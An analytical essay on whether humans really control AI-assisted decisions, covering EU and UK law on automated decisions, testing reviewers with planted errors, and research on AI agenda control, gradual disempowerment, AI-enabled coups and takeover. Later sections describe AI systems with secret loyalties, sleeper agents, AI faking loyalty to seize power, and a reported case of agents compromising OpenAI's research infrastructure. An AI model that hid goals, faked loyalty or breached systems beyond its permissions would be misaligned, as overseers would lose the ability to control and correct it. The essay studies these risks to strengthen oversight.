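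In the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA said that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

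Chiodo and colleagues interpret the ruling to mean that the lender's staff were in effect doing trivial monitoring, although they could formally have approved a loan despite a poor score. They also say the court found that SCHUFA had violated the GDPR, which overstates the ruling. The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 and left the German court to decide whether national law permitted the scoring.

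If the officer departs from 2% of each kind of recommendation, she refuses 294 of the 300 claims the AI recommends refusing. A court might well conclude that she draws strongly on its output. But, like a ResQu score, a high rate of agreement cannot show whether she relied on the AI or reached the same answers on her own.

A British benefits office would come under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaces the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it. The Act allows more such decisions than the EU's rule does, provided that the people affected have safeguards, including a way to obtain human intervention.

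Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before anyone signs a decision. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias named in the Act.

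These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

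Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For instance, the vendor did not set the officer's 90 seconds. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But the trial with AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it.

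| Rule or ruling | What matters | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, read literally | Whether a person took part in the decision | A reviewer who approves everything |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber, 2023 | What the organisation can prove about the reviewers' role and qualifications | A careful, well-documented review that fails to find errors |
| SCHUFA ruling, 2023 | How strongly the person or firm making the final decision relies on the system | Whether high agreement comes from reliance or independent judgement |
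| AI Act, Article 14 | Whether the system's design lets people understand, override and stop it | Workloads, targets and penalties where people use the system |

None of the four expressly requires the department to measure how many wrong recommendations its officers catch. A court usually hears about one claimant or a small group, so it has little opportunity to calculate that figure, but the department could calculate it from its files.

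### What a signature is good for

A signature can still be useful to a claimant even if the officer did not read the file. A signed and dated decision shows the claimant that the office has finished considering the claim, what it decided and when the time to appeal starts. Without a clear final decision, a claimant might spend months asking whether the office had refused the claim or was still processing it.

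A signature also identifies someone who can be asked what happened. The officer may report that the payslip was missing from her screen, which the department might not otherwise have found out. But an organisation can be held answerable without a signature. *The Ineliminable Anchor* mentions a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed. A signature is most useful for tracing a decision within an organisation that is already answerable for it.

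Having to sign may also make people more careful, but this probably depends on what they expect to be judged on, as it did in the flight-simulator experiment on accountability.

These are good reasons to keep the signature, but they show only that someone took formal responsibility for a decision and that the claimant can challenge it, which is a weaker conclusion than the department head's.

### Evidence that would make the argument sound

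The EDPS briefing proposes that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations start by presuming that the system is making the decisions by itself, and so put effective oversight in place. The EDPS offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. Under this approach, the department head would need evidence for each step of the argument before claiming that the officer is in control.

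The second and third steps need only ordinary records. The head could produce the rule that gives the officer her authority, and logs showing that claimants received the payments she approved against the AI's advice. Personnel records could show whether officers who overrule the AI often receive worse appraisals or miss their targets.

For the fourth step, the office would have to test her. Staff could take old claims whose correct outcome is known, attach wrong recommendations to some, and mix them all into her normal work, making sure that no real claimant received the resulting decisions. If she caught 7 of 60 planted errors, her estimated detection rate would be 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%. If she caught 54, it would be 90%, with an interval of about 80% to 95%. The other old claims should carry correct recommendations, so that the office can count how many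 she wrongly overturns. She might check more carefully if she knew that some files were tests, but the office could keep that benefit by continuing the tests indefinitely.

The office should report the results separately for different kinds of claim. Officers could catch 90% of errors overall but only a third of those in self-employed carers' files.

A second test could show why officers miss errors. Some officers would decide the planted cases with the wrong recommendation, and others would decide the same cases with no recommendation. The trial with doctors lacked this comparison. If both groups got the cases wrong, officers would probably need more time, documents or training. If only the group with the recommendation did, it was misleading them, and the office could try having officers record their own view before seeing the recommendation.

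The fifth step requires looking beyond the officer's files. Someone would have to sample claims that software closed before they reached her and check whether the documents and options on her screen were enough to make the right decision.

The detection rate should be higher when an error does more harm or is harder for the office to reverse. Green proposes that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. Under this proposal, the public should be able to review and approve the justification. If the department head had planted errors in a trial before buying the system, the office could have learned how many its officers would miss before any claimant lost money.

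## Claims that humans or AI systems hold power

Parliaments, company boards and electorates decide as groups, unlike the benefits officer, who signs each decision alone. Claims that "humans are in charge" or that "AI is taking over" are mostly about such groups. Social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision, can make these claims more exact. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the theory to AI.

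### Decisive coalitions

In social choice theory, a set of members is a decisive coalition for two options if the group chooses whichever of the two all of them prefer, whatever everyone else wants. The coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics for tracking human agency: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. They also describe three routes by which AI can reduce human agency:

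- human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people have decision-making roles;
- AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power and so change who belongs to the deciding groups;
- AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who decide.

If a committee of five people chooses by majority vote among six ways of spending a grant, any three members can settle a vote between two options. There are therefore ten minimal winning coalitions.

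| Arrangement | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Minimal coalitions made up only of people | Pairings open to the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Two people leave and nobody replaces them | 3 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| AI systems take two of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 1 | 15 |
| AI systems take three of the five seats | 10 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Five people vote on two options that an AI shortlists | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

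When AI systems take two of the five seats, the number and size of the minimal winning coalitions stay the same, and only their membership changes. When AI systems take three seats, they can carry any vote by themselves, and the two remaining people cannot carry a vote without an AI's support.

When an AI narrows six options to a shortlist of two, people still hold every seat and every vote on the committee. But six options make 15 possible pairs, and the members now decide between only one of them. Suppose a majority would prefer option A to all the others, B to all those below it, and so on down to F. A then wins only in the five pairs that include it. Whoever picks the shortlist can secure any option except F by pairing it with one the majority likes less. For example, the AI can secure E by pairing it with F.

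In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes, because people would not know about the options an AI had left out. Still, a shortlist need not leave the committee worse off. If the AI always includes A, the members choose what they would have chosen from the full list, only faster. Their effective control depends on what would happen if the AI left A out. Members who know the subject and can add options might put it back, but those who learn about the options only from the AI probably would not.

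### The end state and the officer's place in the model

In the formal end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. In the interview, Boudreaux describes this as a world where AI systems are in control. He gives three reasons why people might not recover power: the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

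The formal description also fits very different arrangements. A human dictator is a coalition of one that is decisive for everything. If a committee of five can act only when all its members agree, its only minimal coalition is all five of them. The description therefore has to be used together with the metric for composition, and even then someone has to judge whether the coalition contains the right people.

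Under the rules of the benefits office, the officer is also a decisive coalition of one, since she can choose between payment and refusal in every file. Yet she signs 88 of the 100 errors the AI makes each week. A decisive coalition can secure the outcome its members prefer, but she often does not know which decision would serve her aims.

Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in high-stakes areas, such as military applications and critical infrastructure. The benefits office would pass a test that only counted people. It might fail another test they recommend, of whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. To pass, the department would need staff who could still assess claims without the AI.

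Boudreaux also proposes watching how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If the vendor halved the AI's errors and the officer kept her present habits, she would overrule it about 14 times a week instead of 20, although her ability to correct an error would be the same. Persuasion also makes power harder to assess, because an AI that persuades all five committee members can determine their decision without having a seat on the committee or drawing up a shortlist.

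### Keeping votes and property while losing influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Its premise is that all three now serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. All three also depend on human work and thought, which gives them an incentive to keep people alive, educated and fairly content.

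They give the example of a cup of coffee, which consumers can buy because farmers, logistics workers and baristas produce it, mostly out of self-interest, and because the consumers have money, mainly from their own work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and payment for labour is about 60%. If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply, money would no longer flow mainly to workers. Strikers would lose their leverage, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

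Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this, since firms that insist on close human oversight may lose out to those that do not. The effects could also reinforce each other, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

The argument begins with the difference between legal authority and causal influence. Citizens would keep the right to choose a government, and shareholders would keep the right to direct a company, but using those rights would have less effect. This part is plausible. Workers, for example, would still have the right to strike if AI made strikes harmless to employers.

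Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people keep substantial wealth but lose their relative economic influence. They say that humanity would then lose the ability to direct economic resources toward its chosen ends. This does not necessarily follow, because people's effective control can grow while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people direct falls from 100% to 20%. People then direct twice as many resources as before. They may be more able to get better housing and medicine, but less able to stop the rest of the economy from covering farmland with data centres.

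The inference would be sound if AI activity left people without things they needed, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure that people depend on. But these are additional claims about scarcity and investment, which a falling share of influence does not establish.

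The argument also depends on a premise about ownership. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. Shareholders today cannot follow most of what their managers do either, yet they can sometimes get what they want through audits, incentives and dismissals. Owners of AI-run firms could do the same only if those tools still worked when the managers, and perhaps the auditors, were AI systems.

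Even owners with complete control of their own firms might be unable to stop the overall trend toward automation. An owner who kept people in charge of every decision could lose customers to a competitor, while the rest of the economy automated anyway. Boudreaux makes a similar point, that millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could leave no human really deciding anything. A law that bound every firm would give owners a better option, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that politicians would pass one, because the same economic pressures would act on them. They also think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A firm's AI could do exactly what the firm wanted and still add to the pressure on everyone else.

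### Rulers who no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues worry that nobody will be in control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar instead argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let one person or a very small group seize control of a state. Their report was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. A head of state may have the legal authority to command an army, but has effective control only if the soldiers obey. AI systems loyal to one person could replace the people who might refuse. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military deploys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The law still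 limits the leader's authority, but no soldiers are left to enforce that limit by disobeying.

The number of people who must cooperate can therefore fall without any change to the constitution. Two of Forethought's proposals would raise it again: governments would buy military AI from several providers, and no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup.

Forethought also describes secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might direct its AI workforce to build new systems that were secretly loyal to him. Those systems would design their successors to be loyal to him too, until some were deployed in the army. A general could then have full legal authority over robots that had obeyed her in every exercise, but not control them if the company head wanted something else. Her record of command would be no better evidence of control than the officer's record in a week when the AI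 made no errors.

Forethought expects hidden loyalties in AI models to be very hard to detect, especially if the company that developed the model has much better technology than the people checking it. Researchers have already built demonstration "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought recommends examining a model's training data and training code as well as its behaviour.

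Replacing people with AI would certainly strengthen a leader against other people, but it would not necessarily give him control of the AI. He would rely on AI systems to tell him what millions of other AI systems were doing, and he might have even less time for each decision than the officer's 90 seconds. Forethought accepts that AI systems could fake their loyalty, help a coup succeed and later take power themselves. A leader could thus be to blame for a coup he ordered and still lose the power he gained from it.

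The report's three risk factors, which also include exclusive access to powerful AI, all depend on systems much more capable than those of 2025. The scenarios show how command and control could separate, but include no estimate of how often that would happen.

### What would follow if AI systems acquired power

Another argument concerns takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Much of the debate is about whether they could. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) mostly assumes that they will and asks what this would mean for people, though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

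By AI power, Bales means roughly the possession of things that help with many different goals, such as money or useful technology. These are means of control, and having them does not guarantee the result. They also need not come at anyone's expense, since two people who trade can both end up richer. So an argument from AI power to human disempowerment has to explain what people would lose. Bales distinguishes three possibilities:

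- Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people, in the sense that they can get people to do things they would not otherwise do. Power over someone is not always illegitimate. A basketball coach has it over players who accept the coach's decisions and benefit from them.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build good lives, for example by finding food and shelter or forming relationships.
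- Disenfranchisement means that humanity lacks influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement and incapacitation can occur separately. If people lived comfortably in a world where AI systems made every large decision, they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales uses "disenfranchisement" more broadly than Moon and Boudreaux do. The committee with the AI shortlist has lost no seats, so it has not been disenfranchised in Moon and Boudreaux's sense. If all of humanity's important decisions went through such shortlists, Bales might well say that people had lost much of their influence.

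A claim of domination combines a claim about effective control with a judgement about legitimacy. Bales allows that AI systems could dominate people merely by being able to control them, even if they never used that ability and had not changed anything people do. He finds that domination of this kind follows fairly easily from his assumptions, and he concentrates on whether AI systems would exercise such power.

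However, his definition of disenfranchisement refers to influence, and people could keep a great deal of influence while having very little control. For example, wars and industrial accidents might keep changing civilisation's course even if nobody could steer it. Evidence that human actions still made a difference would therefore be weak reassurance.

Bales concludes that AI power could lead to human disempowerment in various ways, but that the most radical forms would require extremely strong AI empowerment. He considers the case for expecting AI to become that powerful speculative. His paper starts from the assumption that AI systems gain power, so it is not evidence that a takeover is likely.

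### What it means for Claude to lead research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index for this. Anthropic said its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

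"Leads" is AL4 on a scale that the research organisation Epoch AI developed, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at this level can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

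The 26% therefore measures who carries out the work. It does not measure the share of research decisions Claude makes or how many of its mistakes a supervisor would catch. By a similar standard, the benefits AI might count as leading all 1,000 claims, because it prepares each one under the officer's supervision. Anthropic built the index from internal records, including workplace messages on Slack. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

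Some news reports turned the figure into a claim about authority or control. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* said Claude was "directing" more than a quarter of the company's research and development. ABC Color's headline, *Claude ya hace por sí solo una cuarta parte del trabajo* (2026), said Claude did a quarter of the work "by itself", although the article mentioned human supervision. Yet Anthropic had reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude still had large performance gaps in using judgement to choose goals.

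The September post also gives figures that relate more directly to control. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out. It blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached human reviewers.

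Like the officer's 20 overrulings, these numbers leave out the actions that somebody should have stopped but did not. Planting known violations among the agents' actions would help to estimate how many are missed.

The independent evaluator METR looked at causal influence instead, by asking how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This estimate does not settle who controls the research, because a company can be moving twice as fast because of AI and still be able to stop.

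The assessment also made Anthropic answerable, within limits, to an outside organization. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could examine the evidence and publish its judgement, but the public cannot fully check how METR reached that judgement from the evidence.

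### What it means for people to set priorities

OpenAI's statement came eleven days before Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company "still set our research priorities", and they decide which findings are worth following up and whether to expand, halt or release a system. Fortune (2026) reported this as OpenAI stressing that humans "remain in charge".

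The statement is mainly about who has authority inside the company and who makes the final decisions. It could be entirely true even if the people making those decisions rarely noticed when an AI's analysis had misled them.

OpenAI's accompanying measurements are about other things. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) points out that this counts the agents' total running time, not how much human work they could replace. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text that coding agents produced. This seems to support the statement about priorities, but the amount of text is a poor guide to influence, because a one-line recommendation to abandon a project could matter more than thousands of lines of code.

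Agents could also influence priorities without doing any planning. OpenAI found that the use of agents had grown in every category of research work, including the analysis of experiments. If researchers decide what to pursue next from results that agents have selected and summarised, the agents may have some agenda control, even though people make every choice. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this is happening.

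Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention, so people were evidently still steering much of the work. The figure does not measure how reliably they did so, because it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

The events of that summer provide better evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment. People at OpenAI could therefore stop the training, though they had failed to prevent the breach.

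In August, OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. During the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This is consistent with the restrictions having succeeded if they were meant to keep Astra in a more secure environment, but they would have done very little to slow the company's research as a whole. Whether the people at OpenAI had effective control therefore depends on which of these aims they had.

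### Reliance and excuses

When someone nearly always follows an AI's advice, people can make the opposite mistake and conclude that the AI has taken over. Suppose two ministers have the same legal authority, and each approves 49 of every 50 proposals that an AI system drafts. Their staff then slip seriously flawed proposals into the pile. One minister rejects nine out of ten of these, and the other rejects one out of ten. The first minister has considerable control over the kinds of flaws tested, and approves most proposals because most are good. The second has little control over those flaws, even though he could reject any proposal.

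Suppose each minister misses a flaw in a proposal that then harms people, and both say they followed the AI. Following the AI does not by itself excuse either of them. The first may have a good excuse if she checked carefully and could not reasonably have found the flaw. For the second, it matters whether he lacked the time and information to check or chose not to.

Both ministers would have to explain the decision to parliament, even if they had a good excuse. Parliament could also ask the second minister what he did after seeing the test results. If he left his checks unchanged, he could no longer say that he had not known how little they caught.
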